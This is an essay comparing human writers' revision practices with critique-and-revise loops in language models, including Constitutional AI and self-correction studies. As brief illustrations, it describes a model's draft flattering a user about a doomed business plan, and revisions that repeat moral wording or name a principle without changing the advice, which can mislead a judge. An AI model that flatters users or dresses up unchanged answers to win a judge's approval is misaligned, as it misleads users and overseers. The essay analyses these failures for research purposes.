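# Does Self-Critique Improve Adherence to Values or Only Change the Wording?

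## The critique-and-revise loop in writers and in language models

Self-critique means judging one's own draft, stating what is wrong with it and then rewriting it. Writing teachers have asked students to do this for decades. Since about 2022, developers have done something similar with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by prompting a model to criticise the answer it has just given and produce a better one. Both writers and models often repeat these steps, so the process can be called a "critique-and-revise loop".

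Much of the interest in the loop concerns values. Developers want a model's answers to follow written principles, such as "do not help people commit crimes", and they call a list of such principles a constitution. If a model can check its own answers against these principles and fix any violations, people have far fewer answers to check by hand. A revision may remove a real violation, but it may also change only the wording or respond to a criticism the draft didn't deserve.

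### How writers revise

For most of the twentieth century, American teachers treated revision as copy-editing, correcting the spelling, grammar and usage of an otherwise finished text. Guislain's *Revision* (1988) describes how that view gave way from the 1970s on, as researchers began to study what writers do while they compose. Jill Fitzgerald's 1987 definition, which Haar quotes in full in *Definitions and Distinctions*, came out of this research. Fitzgerald defines revision as making any change at any point in the writing. The writer notices a discrepancy between the text she intended and the text she has, decides what to change and how, and makes the change. The change can be major or minor, and she can make it in her head before she writes anything down. It "may or may not affect meaning of the text", and the definition does not require it to improve the text.

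In 1983, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who studied how children write, split revision into three operations, which they called compare, diagnose and operate. The writer compares the text with her intentions to determine whether there is a problem. If there is, she works out what it is, then picks a tactic and carries it out. Plainer names for these steps are detection, diagnosis and repair.

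A writer can also go through the cycle without changing the text. If the comparison turns up no problem, she carries on. If she diagnoses a problem, she may change her intentions instead of the text, an option that appears in the diagram Guislain reproduces. For example, a student who set out to argue against school uniforms, and finds that her best paragraph argues for them, can rewrite the paragraph or change her mind.

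Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* explains that writers tend to read the version they have in mind instead of the one on the page. This makes the first step hard, because a writer who does that will find no mismatch to diagnose. To see where the cycle fails, Scardamalia and Bereiter led ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades through it one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the child chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained the choice to the researcher, chose one of six tactics and attempted the revision. According to Guislain, the children mostly chose fitting evaluations, but only the eighth-graders could, on average, give a fitting reason for them.

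### The loop in Constitutional AI

The best-known critique-and-revise loop for language models comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model that Anthropic had trained on human ratings of helpfulness alone. They gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app that the researchers invented.

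The researchers then give the model a critique request, a pre-written instruction containing the principle, which is to identify the specific ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical, illegal and so on. In this example, the model's critique is that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next comes a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hack. Finally, the researchers put the revised answer directly after the user's question, in place of the draft. The exchange now has the same form as at the start, so the procedure can be repeated.

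Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so they showed it a few examples of each.

In Scardamalia and Bereiter's terms, the critique combines comparing and diagnosing, the revision is the operation, and the principle takes the place of the writer's intention. But the loop lacks the writer's option of leaving the text unchanged. The critique request quoted in the wifi case presupposes that the answer was harmful, and a revision follows whatever the critique contains. In one transcript from the paper's appendix, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives tips. The first revision replaces the tips with advice against theft and a pointer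 to food banks. The second critique calls that answer perfect, yet a nearly identical second revision follows. The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned a child, and the fourth revision drops the statement that stealing is illegal. Only the first round improved the answer much, which fits the researchers' general impression that the first revision made most of the improvement even when the critiques were inaccurate.

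### An invented example: the scooter plan

Real transcripts are messy, so an invented case makes the possible outcomes easier to tell apart. Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a plan to rent electric scooters to tourists in a seaside town. The plan correctly estimates that each ride will sell for $6 and cost $3.50 to provide. Its only flaw, which is fatal, is that the town council has banned rental scooters from the streets, a fact the plan mentions in passing. The model is meant to tell users what they need to hear, but its draft flatters the user by calling the plan brilliant and recommends ordering the scooters.

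This draft could be revised in three ways. The first revision only changes "brilliant" to "promising". This is a surface change, because it still advises the user to order the scooters. The second mentions the ban and advises the user not to order anything unless the council changes its rule. This is a substantive change, and it repairs the breach. The third keeps the praise but warns that $6 a ride will not cover costs and recommends charging $9. This is a confabulated change, because $6 does cover costs and the revision corrects a fault the draft did not have.

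The pricing revision changes the answer's meaning as much as the revision that names the ban, and it may even sound more rigorous because it includes numbers. A judge who reads the answers but not the plan cannot tell which one helped the user.

### Three procedures that share a name

Researchers use "self-correction" for procedures that differ in what the model knows and when. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, use it for an instruction given before the answer. They tested models on questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In one condition the researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, and in another they also had the model write out how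 to avoid bias before it chose. With both additions, their largest model's bias score was 84% lower than with the question alone. The effect is large, but the model never has a draft to criticise. The equivalent in the scooter case would be to tell the model at the outset to be frank about serious flaws.

Intrinsic self-correction starts from a finished draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, define it as a model's attempt to correct its answer using its own capabilities, without external feedback. They prompt the model three times: to answer the question, to review its answer and produce feedback, and to answer again using that feedback. For some models, their default review prompt told the model to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect, which is more neutral than the request in the wifi example.

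Revision with external feedback uses information about the draft that does not come from its author, such as a teacher's comment, the result of running a piece of code, a search result or another model's verdict. Someone who replied "check the council's rules" to the flattering draft would be giving external feedback. Whether a model receives such feedback can decide the outcome of an experiment. On a set of 1,319 school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 75.9% right at the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 84.3%. When they let the model judge its answers without the key, the score fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision. The key had prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats the intrinsic setting as the more direct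 test because gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, classes Constitutional AI's revisions as intrinsic. This seems right, since the principle describes what to look for but not whether or where a particular draft went wrong. (A critique request that presupposes harm does hint that the draft is harmful, and the hint was often correct for prompts written to elicit harm.) But the survey also considers the comparison between draft and revision unfair, because nobody had told the model to be harmless when it wrote the draft. The critique request therefore added a new instruction as well as a chance to revise.

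Huang and colleagues show how much the wording of the first prompt can matter. They used a task where the output must contain a list of required words. With the prompts from an earlier study, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the first prompt had been vague about the requirement. When they stated it clearly, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. By the same reasoning, if a model would have named the scooter ban when told at the start to be frank, its critique only supplied that instruction late. This distinction is important for judging whether a model can find its own breaches of a principle, but it hardly matters for Anthropic's purpose, which was to get better answers to train on.

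### Why a breach of a principle is harder to settle than a wrong sum

Most experiments on self-correction have used sums, code and factual questions, where checking can be simple. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers, and anyone can see whether the result is 24. A breach of a principle, or normative error, often has no answer key. The cab question does have one, because the story gives no grounds for either answer, and so does the scooter example, because its writer put the flaw there.

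Other cases in Ganguli and colleagues' experiments have no single correct answer. They measured how closely a model's choice of "his" or "her" for an occupation followed the real share of women in it, and found that instructions could push the correlation close to 0 or close to 1. They do not claim to know which is fairer. They also asked models whether to admit a student to a law school course, varying only the student's race. The largest model favoured white over Black students by 3% without instructions, and Black over white students by 7% when told not to rely on race and to reason first. That is an over-correction if fairness means equal treatment, but the researchers note that it may be desirable where a decision attempts to correct for historical injustice and local law allows it. Whether the result is an error therefore depends on context, which is not true of a mistake in arithmetic.

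Principles can also conflict with one another. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues remark, completely useless; in Anthropic's earlier work, training for harmlessness had made models evasive. A loop that applies one principle at a time can therefore move an answer back and forth. In the grocery-store transcript, the third critique calls for stating explicitly that theft is illegal, and the fourth calls for removing that statement. The same problem would be likely to arise with the scooter plan if the constitution also contained a principle about encouraging people, since "promising" might then seem a reasonable compromise. So researchers mostly measure value adherence, the degree to which an answer satisfies the stated principles, by the verdicts of human raters or of a judge model, a language model that scores other models'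 answers, though those verdicts can also be wrong.

### Where the analogy stops

In Scardamalia and Bereiter's cycle, the writer compares her text with what she meant to say. A mismatch is a failure by her own standard, which she is free to drop. In Constitutional AI, the model receives a randomly chosen standard from outside after it has finished its draft, and it cannot change that standard. The loop runs the same way whether or not the model has anything like an intention of its own.

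The explanations for failure may not carry over from writers to language models either. In *The Effects of Strategy Instruction with a CDO Procedure*, Sherman (2011) studied sixth-graders who learned the compare-diagnose-operate routine. The study reviews research that attributes much of children's weak revising to spelling and handwriting, which take up the attention needed to judge meaning. A language model doesn't write by hand, so if it too changes only the surface of a draft, the cause is probably different.

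Students also learn between drafts. A child who has seen why a paragraph fails may write the next one differently, and teachers assign revision largely for that reason. Prompting a model to revise doesn't change its weights, the numbers set by training. It changes only the text the model works from, which is normally gone when the conversation ends, so a model that called one user's doomed scooter plan brilliant is the same model when the next user brings one. Anthropic got a lasting effect only by also training a model on the revised answers.

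## Telling a change of wording from a change of substance

The three scooter revisions were easy to sort because the case was invented. A researcher with thousands of real revisions needs a rule that different people, or a program, can apply with the same result. Writing researchers faced this problem decades earlier. In 1980, Nancy Sommers compared revisions by college freshmen and experienced writers. She recorded whether each change was a deletion, substitution, addition or reordering, and whether it affected a word, a phrase, a sentence or the whole theme. As Guislain points out, this scheme does not separate changes of form from changes of meaning. Deleting a sentence counts as the same kind of change whether the sentence repeated a point or contained the argument.

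### Faigley and Witte's taxonomy

In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a taxonomy that sorts revisions by their effect on meaning. They called a revision a text-base change if it adds new information or removes old information, and a surface change if it does neither. Information counts as new only if a reader could not have inferred it from the original text.

They then divided each group in two. Surface changes are either formal, such as corrections to spelling and punctuation, or meaning-preserving, which covers paraphrase. Text-base changes belong to the microstructure if they "would not affect a summary of a text" and to the macrostructure if they would. Here is one edit of each class to the flattering scooter answer:

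| Class | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (surface) | Corrects spelling, punctuation or format | "I recomend" becomes "I recommend" |
| Meaning-preserving (surface) | Puts the same content in other words | "I recommend ordering the scooters" becomes "My advice is to order the scooters" |
| Microstructure (text-base) | Adds or removes a detail that a summary would leave out | The answer adds that helmets should come in two sizes |
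| Macrostructure (text-base) | Changes what a summary would contain | The answer names the council's ban and advises against ordering |

Some edits are borderline. A strict coder might classify a change from "brilliant" to "promising" as microstructure, since "promising" is weaker praise.

The summary test works better for advice than for harmful details. Suppose a model declines to help someone hack a neighbour's wifi and explains why at length, but mentions in passing the name of an app that would do it. Deleting the name wouldn't change the summary, so it counts as a microstructure change, even though it removes the entire breach. The revision that raised the scooter price to $9 is a macrostructure change but fixes nothing. The taxonomy measures how much the meaning changed, so a researcher has to check separately whether the change was an improvement.

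### Software that sorts revisions

Sorting revisions by hand is slow, so Zhang and Litman (2015), in *Annotation and Classification of Argumentative Writing Revisions*, tried to automate it for high-school essays. They paired each sentence of the first draft with the most similar sentence of the second. They counted an unmatched sentence as an addition or a deletion, and a pair that differed as a modification. Human annotators then labelled each revision by its purpose. The surface purposes were organisation, word usage and conventions such as grammar and spelling, and the text-based purposes were claims, reasoning, evidence, rebuttals and general content.

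One student, writing about Dante's *Inferno*, replaced Saddam Hussein and Osama bin Laden with Fidel Castro as the example of a wrathful person. The new name changes the claim, and "come" had to become "comes", so the revision has both a text-based purpose (changing the content) and a surface purpose (changing the wording). The annotators still agreed well, with agreement scores between 0.74 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

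Zhang and Litman also compared the number of revisions with the scores experts had given both drafts of 47 Dante essays. They controlled for the first draft's score and found a correlation of 0.55 between the number of text-based revisions and the second draft's score. For surface revisions the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Their classifier did less well than the annotators. It used clues such as a sentence's position, the names in it and the number of spelling mistakes, and its F-score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, was about 55. Always guessing the more common class scored 37. Replacing the annotators' labels with the classifier's hardly changed the correlation with the second score, but this is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because 896 of the 965 text-based revisions in these essays were added or deleted sentences, which the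 scheme automatically treats as text-based. The classifier only had to decide about the 366 modified sentences, which are harder to classify and matter most for finding out whether a model has merely reworded its draft.

The automatic rule for additions would also cause problems with language models. If a model only adds "It is always important to act responsibly" to an answer, the rule counts the addition as a text-based revision.

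Newer classifiers score much higher. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, separated surface from content revisions with a classifier built on BERT, an early and fairly small language model. The classifier scored 0.96 out of 1, but this is not quite comparable with the 2015 result because it also handled added and deleted sentences. It had been trained on college essays, and the researchers applied it to essays from grades four to eight.

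*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the field that grew out of this work. Researchers now try to identify the purposes behind edits, which they call "edit intentions". Many of their schemes keep Faigley and Witte's main division. A typical one counts fluency and formatting edits as surface changes, and elaboration, verification and simplification as changes of meaning. ITERATER, a widely used collection of revisions, has a flatter set of labels: fluency, coherence, clarity, style, meaning-changed, and a category for the rest (*Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, 2026).

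Neither set has a label for edits that make a text follow a principle. An edit that removes an insult from an answer might be labelled style or meaning-changed, depending on the annotator. The public collections come mainly from Wikipedia, academic papers and student essays, and Lan and colleagues warn that automatic labelling is sensitive to a change of domain. A labeller's high score on student essays is therefore weak evidence that it will label edits to chatbot answers correctly. Researchers can instead prompt a large language model to label edits without training it for the task, but this raises problems of cost, consistency and reproducibility.

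### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

The amount of text changed is not a reliable sign of a change in substance, though it is much simpler to measure. Isaacs's *Process Writing Instruction in Practice* gives two examples from a ninth-grade class whose students were writing letters from characters in *Romeo and Juliet*. Bart changed "you" and "your" to "thee", "thou" and "thy" throughout a passage. He altered nearly every sentence, but the only new information was in one added sentence, which dates the trouble between the lovers to a masquerade ball. Another student, Samuel, changed the number in a comic boast from 2 to 100 after his classmates had discussed the draft with him. Isaacs expects most researchers to call this superficial but argues that it was a smart revision for his audience. By Faigley and Witte's definition it is a change of meaning, since no reader could have inferred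 100 from 2.

The small words that matter in principles and rules are often modal verbs. "You may check the council's rules before you order" offers the scooter user a suggestion, but replacing "may" with "must" makes checking a condition. The diagram of the taxonomy that Guislain reproduces lists "modality" among the formal changes, next to spelling and punctuation. Faigley and Witte probably had grammatical slips in mind, because their definition would make the change from "may" to "must" a text-base change. A coder who used only the diagram would classify it as copy-editing.

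Edit distance, the usual measure of a revision's size, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counted in letters, changing "may" to "must" takes three edits and changing "brilliant" to "wonderful" takes nine, though the first change matters more. Lan and colleagues note that such methods compare only the surface of the text, so they can miss paraphrases and moved passages.

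Embedding distance is meant to do better. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This helps a program match sentences in the new draft to sentences in the old one, even after heavy rewording. But comparing two whole answers this way produces only one number. Two long answers that differ only in "may" and "must" will usually have close embeddings, while two equivalent answers written in very different styles may be further apart. The distance also doesn't show whether a change made the draft better or worse, so a repair and a new mistake can be equally far from it.

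Counting revisions requires deciding what counts as one. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (Tian, Potter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writer who changes "in a week" to "in a few weeks". Software may record an inserted word and a replaced word, though the writer made a single decision. The researchers had experts group the edits in 113 undergraduate essays into purposeful units, then tested whether language models could do the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given instructions and examples, did not beat a simple rule that merges edits with no unchanged text between them. The rule scored 0.825 out of 1, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.859.

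The choice of unit can reverse a finding. In the student essays of *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), each draft had on average 11 content changes and 8 surface changes when the annotators counted by sentence. When they counted smaller pieces of the same drafts, they found 14 content changes and 17 surface changes. *Re3* (2024) gives an example of how this happens. Extending a sentence counts as an addition when the unit is the phrase, but as a modification when the unit is the sentence. So a report that most of a model's edits are cosmetic means little unless it gives the unit.

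### Whether revision helps on balance

Even if a researcher could correctly sort every edit as a change of wording or of substance, she would still need to check whether the revised drafts violate the values less often than the originals, because self-critique can introduce violations as well as remove them.

Call the violation rate of the drafts v. Let r be the repair rate, the share of violating drafts that revision fixes, and let b be the share of sound drafts that revision turns into violations. After revision, the violations consist of old ones that survived, v(1 − r), and new ones, (1 − v)b. The new violation rate is therefore

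v(1 − r) + (1 − v)b

Subtracting this from v leaves vr − (1 − v)b. Revision helps only if it removes more violations than it creates, that is, if vr > (1 − v)b.

A self-critique loop that repairs 60% of violating drafts and spoils 2% of sound ones can lower or raise the violation rate, depending on how many drafts violate the principle to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 drafts do, the loop repairs 60 and spoils 18 of the other 900, which leaves 58 violations and lowers the rate from 10% to 5.8%. If only 10 of 1,000 do, the same loop repairs 6 and spoils about 20, which raises the rate from 1% to about 2.4%. The break-even rate is b/(r + b), where r is the share of violating drafts repaired and b is the share of sound drafts spoiled. Here it is about 3.2%. Below that rate, the loop adds more violations than it removes, even though it is thirty times as likely to repair a given violating draft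 as to spoil a given sound one.

Studies of answer accuracy separate gains from losses in the same way. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the probability that a model keeps a correct answer from the probability that it corrects a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls r the "recovery rate" and b the "harm rate", and points out that an accurate model has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to recover. The small fall that Huang and colleagues saw on school maths problems amounts to a net loss of about 16 answers, which could mean that the model spoiled 16 and repaired none, or that it spoiled 100 and repaired 84.

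More rounds do not solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyses the case where the model sees only its latest answer in each round, so its chances of repairing or spoiling an answer to a given question stay constant. Applied to the loop above, the theory implies that the violation rate moves towards the break-even point wherever it starts. Over three rounds, a rate of 10% falls to 5.8%, 4.2% and 3.6%, while a rate of 1% rises to 2.4%, 2.9% and 3.1%. With a mixture of prompts, r would probably fall after the first round, since the model would fix the easy violations first.

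Researchers often test critique-and-revise loops on prompts written to provoke bad answers, where v is high and almost any competent loop will look useful. But in ordinary use most drafts may be sound, so the result would depend mainly on b. A loop that can leave a draft unchanged should have a lower b than Anthropic's original loop, which could not.

The formula also gives every violation the same weight. A developer might reasonably accept more violations in total if a loop removes working instructions for a crime and adds needless lectures.

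### What can mislead a judge

The values of v, r and b all depend on a judge's verdict about which answers break the principle. In the 10% example, 40 violations survive revision. If the judge accepts half of those because they now sound better, the repair rate will appear to be 80% instead of 60%, and the final violation rate 3.8% instead of 5.8%.

Length might sway a judge. In the Dante essays that Zhang and Litman studied, the average draft grew from 38 sentences to 53 while the average score rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 5. When length and quality rise together, a judge who relies on length will often be right. But that judge will be misled if a model adds three paragraphs on tourism and helmet safety and still tells the user to order the scooters.

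Moral vocabulary can also mislead a judge. The three teachers who compared first and last drafts for Isaacs typically rated a paper as slightly improved even when it had only surface revisions. This was reasonable because the assignment asked for Shakespeare's language. But a judge of value adherence who responds to wording in the same way will credit words like "responsible", "ethical" and "well-being" when the advice has not changed.

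An answer can also name the principle without following it. If the principle requires frankness, a revision might begin "To be completely honest with you, this is a brilliant plan," which is still flattery. The loop makes such sentences likely because the critique request repeats the principle's wording just before the model rewrites its answer. A judge model with the same principle in its instructions may then reward the matching wording. The best of the answers is "Don't order anything, the council has banned rental scooters," which is short and contains no moral language.

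### Checks on the judge

The most direct check is to compare the advice in the draft and the revision. An assessor reads one answer at a time, without knowing which version it is, and records its verdict and what a user who followed it would do next. For the scooter plan, the assessor would record "order the scooters" whether the answer called the plan "promising" or "brilliant". This applies Faigley and Witte's summary test to the decision. Because a summary can miss a harmful detail, the assessor should also list any instructions or facts that the principle forbids, such as the name of the wifi app.

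Another check is to delete the stock phrases from both versions, meaning the sentences that only express good intentions or repeat the principle, and judge them again. If the revision loses its advantage, the advantage came from those phrases. It also helps to add the same phrases to the original draft and see whether its score rises. A sentence that looks like a stock phrase can be a substantive change, so deletions need care. In the grocery-store transcript, the statement that stealing is illegal might look like a stock phrase, but one of the critiques had asked for it.

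Neither check measures b unless the test includes sound drafts. A researcher can write sound drafts and drafts with a single known flaw, then mix them without labels. The results show how often the loop repairs the known flaw and how often it finds something to fix in a sound draft.

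## What inexperienced writers change, and what makes them change more

Since about 1980, researchers who have compared students' drafts have mostly found that students correct and reword without changing the meaning much. Researchers agree less about the cause. Some students may not know how to do more, while others may know how but think that teachers mean tidying the wording when they ask for revision. A student who has misunderstood the task needs only a better instruction, but one without the skill needs teaching. Similar explanations are possible when someone asks a language model to improve its flattering advice about the scooters and it replaces "brilliant" with "promising".

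### How Sommers's students revised

The best-known account of the pattern is Sommers's *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (1980). Textbooks of the time described writing as a fixed sequence of planning, drafting and revising. Sommers objected that this treats writing like speech, where a speaker can correct a mistake only by saying more. She set out to record what writers do when they can go back and change the text.

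She compared twenty first-semester freshmen at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma with twenty experienced adult writers, including journalists, editors and academics. The freshmen had scored between 450 and 600 on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each person wrote an expressive, an explanatory and a persuasive essay and rewrote each one twice, producing 360 texts in all. Each also suggested revisions to an essay by an anonymous author.

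Sommers sorted every change by operation and level, from deleting a word to reordering a whole theme. She also interviewed the writers about their revisions and used their answers to identify each writer's top three concerns, in order, and whether that order changed between drafts.

Most of the students didn't use the word "revision", which they considered a teacher's word. They talked about scratching out, redoing or marking out, and their definitions were mainly about vocabulary. One student described fetching a thesaurus whenever a word seemed bland or trite, an attitude Sommers called a "thesaurus philosophy of writing". The students assumed their meaning was already complete and only the words could be wrong.

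Because of this assumption, they noticed repeated words but missed repeated ideas, even though they worried a lot about repetition. A student might replace the second "important" in a paragraph with "significant" but leave two sentences that make the same point.

It also affected when they stopped revising. If an essay had come easily, they saw no reason to revise it. Otherwise they stopped once they thought they had broken no rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. Sommers found that these rules often had nothing to do with the essay's problems. The same could happen when a language model checks its draft against a constitution, since the draft can satisfy every principle and still have a main fault that none of them covers.

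The students seldom added or reordered material. They changed their ideas only in the introduction, where they sometimes tried two or three opening paragraphs. Sommers says this is partly because they had learned to write a thesis statement before discovering what they wanted to say. Once they had written it, they found it hard to change direction.

When Sommers asked students why they hadn't changed more, they each gave essentially the same answer. They said, "I knew something larger was wrong," but didn't think moving words around would help. They had detected a problem but couldn't diagnose or repair it.

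### What the experienced writers did instead

The experienced writers used their early drafts to look for an argument. One kept writing a first draft until its point became clear, and saw how the smaller arguments fitted together only in the second draft. They then revised to satisfy an imagined reader who had no affection for the text yet. One writer working on an essay about the energy crisis replaced public examples with private ones, which seemed less controversial and therefore more persuasive.

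They mostly left wording until later, though they never ignored it completely. One woman compared herself to Con Edison, New York's power company, cutting off some areas to keep its generators going. In her first two drafts she tried not to edit, and in the third she held back some new ideas so that she would finish.

The experienced writers made most of their changes to sentences, usually by adding or deleting. But unlike the students, they used all four operations and worked at every level.

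Sommers describes these differences without printing the counts, so readers cannot tell how large they were. She treats experience as the main difference between the groups, but the adults were also older, and some wrote or edited for a living. People who revise well may be more likely to become editors. Much of the contrast also depends on the writers' descriptions of their own methods, and professionals may describe a tidier process than they follow. The study is good evidence of how the students understood revision, but weaker evidence of what experience alone would change.

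### Counts from other groups

In a larger study published the same year, Lillian Bridwell followed a hundred twelfth-graders through two drafts and sorted their changes by size, from spelling and punctuation up to the whole text. According to Isaacs, the students most often changed spelling, punctuation and word choice, and none revised at the level of the whole text. Bridwell was surprised that they didn't change more individual sentences, and particularly that they added so few supporting statements.

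*Revising Behaviours of Average and Competent Grade Six Writers* (Verdiel, 1985) summarises a study in which Faigley and Witte used their taxonomy to compare inexperienced college writers with advanced students and expert adults. The advanced students and experts made more changes than the inexperienced writers while writing the first draft. All three groups did most of their revising between the first and second drafts. During the second draft, the advanced students and experts turned to surface changes, while the inexperienced writers made few changes of any kind. A researcher who looked only at the second draft could therefore wrongly conclude that the experts care only about wording.

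Verdiel's own study, a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, had only six participants, but it gives detailed figures. Three average and three competent writers from a sixth-grade class in Calgary thought aloud as they wrote and revised two compositions. One was expressive, meaning that it shared personal feelings and observations. The other was transactional, meaning that it was supposed to get something done. Verdiel classified the changes with Faigley and Witte's taxonomy and found about three surface changes for every change of meaning, except in the expressive compositions of the average writers. The figures for the expressive compositions, in changes per 100 words of the final draft, were as follows:

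| Class of change | Average writers | Competent writers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (surface) | 3.4 | 10.9 |
| Meaning-preserving (surface) | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Microstructure (meaning) | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Macrostructure (meaning) | 0 | 0.4 |
| All changes | 13.1 | 18.2 |

Changes of meaning made up 46% of the average writers' revisions and 23% of the competent writers'. Using this share to measure skill would wrongly rank the average writers above the competent ones. Spelling explains much of the difference. The competent writers made 6.6 spelling changes per 100 words, and the average writers made 1.2. Anita, one of the competent writers, had more ideas than she could write down in time and described her first drafts as messy, with frequent misspellings. Writers who draft quickly leave more errors to correct, and those corrections reduce the percentage of their changes that affect meaning.

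With three children in a group, one child can also account for a whole category. All the macrostructure changes in the table came from one girl, Tara, who made them when she returned to her first draft, before starting the second. The three-to-one ratio agrees with Bridwell's much larger study about where students put their effort, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant.

### Lack of skill or a misunderstood task

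Sommers's interviews support both explanations. The students who sensed that something larger was wrong had no method for dealing with it, which suggests a lack of skill. Those who saw no reason to revise an essay that had come easily had a mistaken "task definition", which is researchers' term for a writer's idea of what revision is for.

One of Verdiel's average writers, a boy called Steven, was evidently able to think about what a reader needs. When he wrote a description, he sometimes imagined that it had to be clear enough for a visiting Martian. But he took revision to mean correcting spelling and punctuation, and by his own account he did not look at his ideas or sentences when he reread. When his teacher wanted him to cut his long stories and give them a finer focus, he usually added more.

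A third possibility is that students change little because copying out a page by hand is tedious. *Revision and writing quality of seventh graders* tested this. For six weeks, one group of students wrote and revised on computers while another used pen and paper. Each student wrote three drafts of six compositions. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of revisions, the share of high-level revisions or the quality of the writing.

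The other two explanations lead to different predictions. If students lack the skill to revise a whole text, telling them to do so should achieve little, but if they have the skill and misunderstand the task, a short explanation should improve their revision almost at once. Wallace and Hayes (1990), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, tested this by giving the same text to two groups of freshmen, 38 students in all, to revise. One group first had eight minutes of instruction in revising globally, which means working on the text as a whole and not only sentence by sentence. The other group was told only to make the text better.

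Judges found that the instructed students did significantly more global revision and produced significantly better texts. Wallace and Hayes also report that the benefit seemed to extend across the group and not just to a few students. Eight minutes of instruction is too short to teach much of a skill, so many of these freshmen could probably revise globally before it.

The experiment leaves some room for doubt. The students were taught how to revise globally, not just told to do it, so they may have learned a useful technique. They were also working on someone else's text, so they did not have to spot their own mistakes, which is harder.

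In *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, Wallace, Hayes and colleagues (1996) addressed the second doubt by having students revise their own drafts of college application letters. Students prompted to revise globally again improved their drafts more than students without the prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same task to basic writers, identified by low verbal SAT scores, and found that the prompt did not help them.

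Ordinary freshmen plausibly had a skill they weren't using and the basic writers lacked it, but the evidence doesn't quite establish this. A significant benefit in one experiment and none in another does not prove that the two populations differ, since the second experiment may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a misunderstanding is the whole problem for every student. It also suggests how to interpret a model's failure to revise well. If a clearer request produces a substantive revision, the model could already do it; otherwise, the model may lack the ability or the request may still be poor.

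### Asking for something definite

"Revise globally" is a demanding instruction because the writer still has to work out what is wrong with the whole text. A narrower goal leaves less to work out. In *Effects of goal setting and procedural facilitation on the revising behavior*, Schwartz, MacArthur and Graham (1995) asked some fifth- and sixth-graders with writing and learning problems to make their papers better and others to add information. The children told to add information made more changes of meaning, especially additions, and their papers improved more.

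The extra changes of meaning are not surprising, since the children's goal was to add new information. The improvement in quality is more informative, although a judge who likes longer papers would also have favoured these children. In 2012, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, classed the study as a randomised controlled trial and gave it the top rating for design. Chance differences between the children at the start are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

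Schwartz and her co-workers also gave some of the children a procedural aid to help them meet the goal of adding information. The aid made no appreciable difference to their revising or their papers. Unless the aid was poor, this suggests that the children could already add information once they knew that was the goal.

Differences in the instructions may explain why children with learning problems benefited from theirs and college students with low test scores did not. A child can add information without first finding the paper's main weakness, but a student has to find it to revise globally. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in the age of the writers, the kind of text and much else.

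Revision goals can also direct writers' attention to the reader. *The effects of content and audience awareness goals for revision* (2008) describes a trial in which fifth- and eighth-graders revised persuasive essays. The researchers randomly assigned each student a general goal, a goal of improving the content, or a goal of improving both the content and its communication to an audience. Students with either specific goal wrote more persuasive essays than those with the general goal. Students with the audience goal were also more likely than the other two groups to consider opposing positions and rebut them.

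This last result is close to what developers want when they give a model a principle. A student who revises an essay to answer the other side has to change its argument, which can't be done by swapping adjectives. Revising a response to follow a principle such as "take opposing views seriously" requires the same kind of change.

Graham, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Do content revising goals change the revising behavior and story writing*, tested whether students keep revising in this way after the specific goals are removed. They randomly divided 22 fourth-graders at risk of writing difficulties into two groups. One group revised four stories, each with a different goal: add a character, set the story on Mars, place it a hundred years in the future, or change the ending. The other group revised four stories with the general goal of making them better. Afterwards, every child wrote and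 revised another story with only the general goal.

The children who had practised with the unusual goals made more text-level revisions than the others. More of their revisions changed the meaning, and raters judged more of them to be improvements. Yet the two groups' finished stories did not differ significantly in length or quality.

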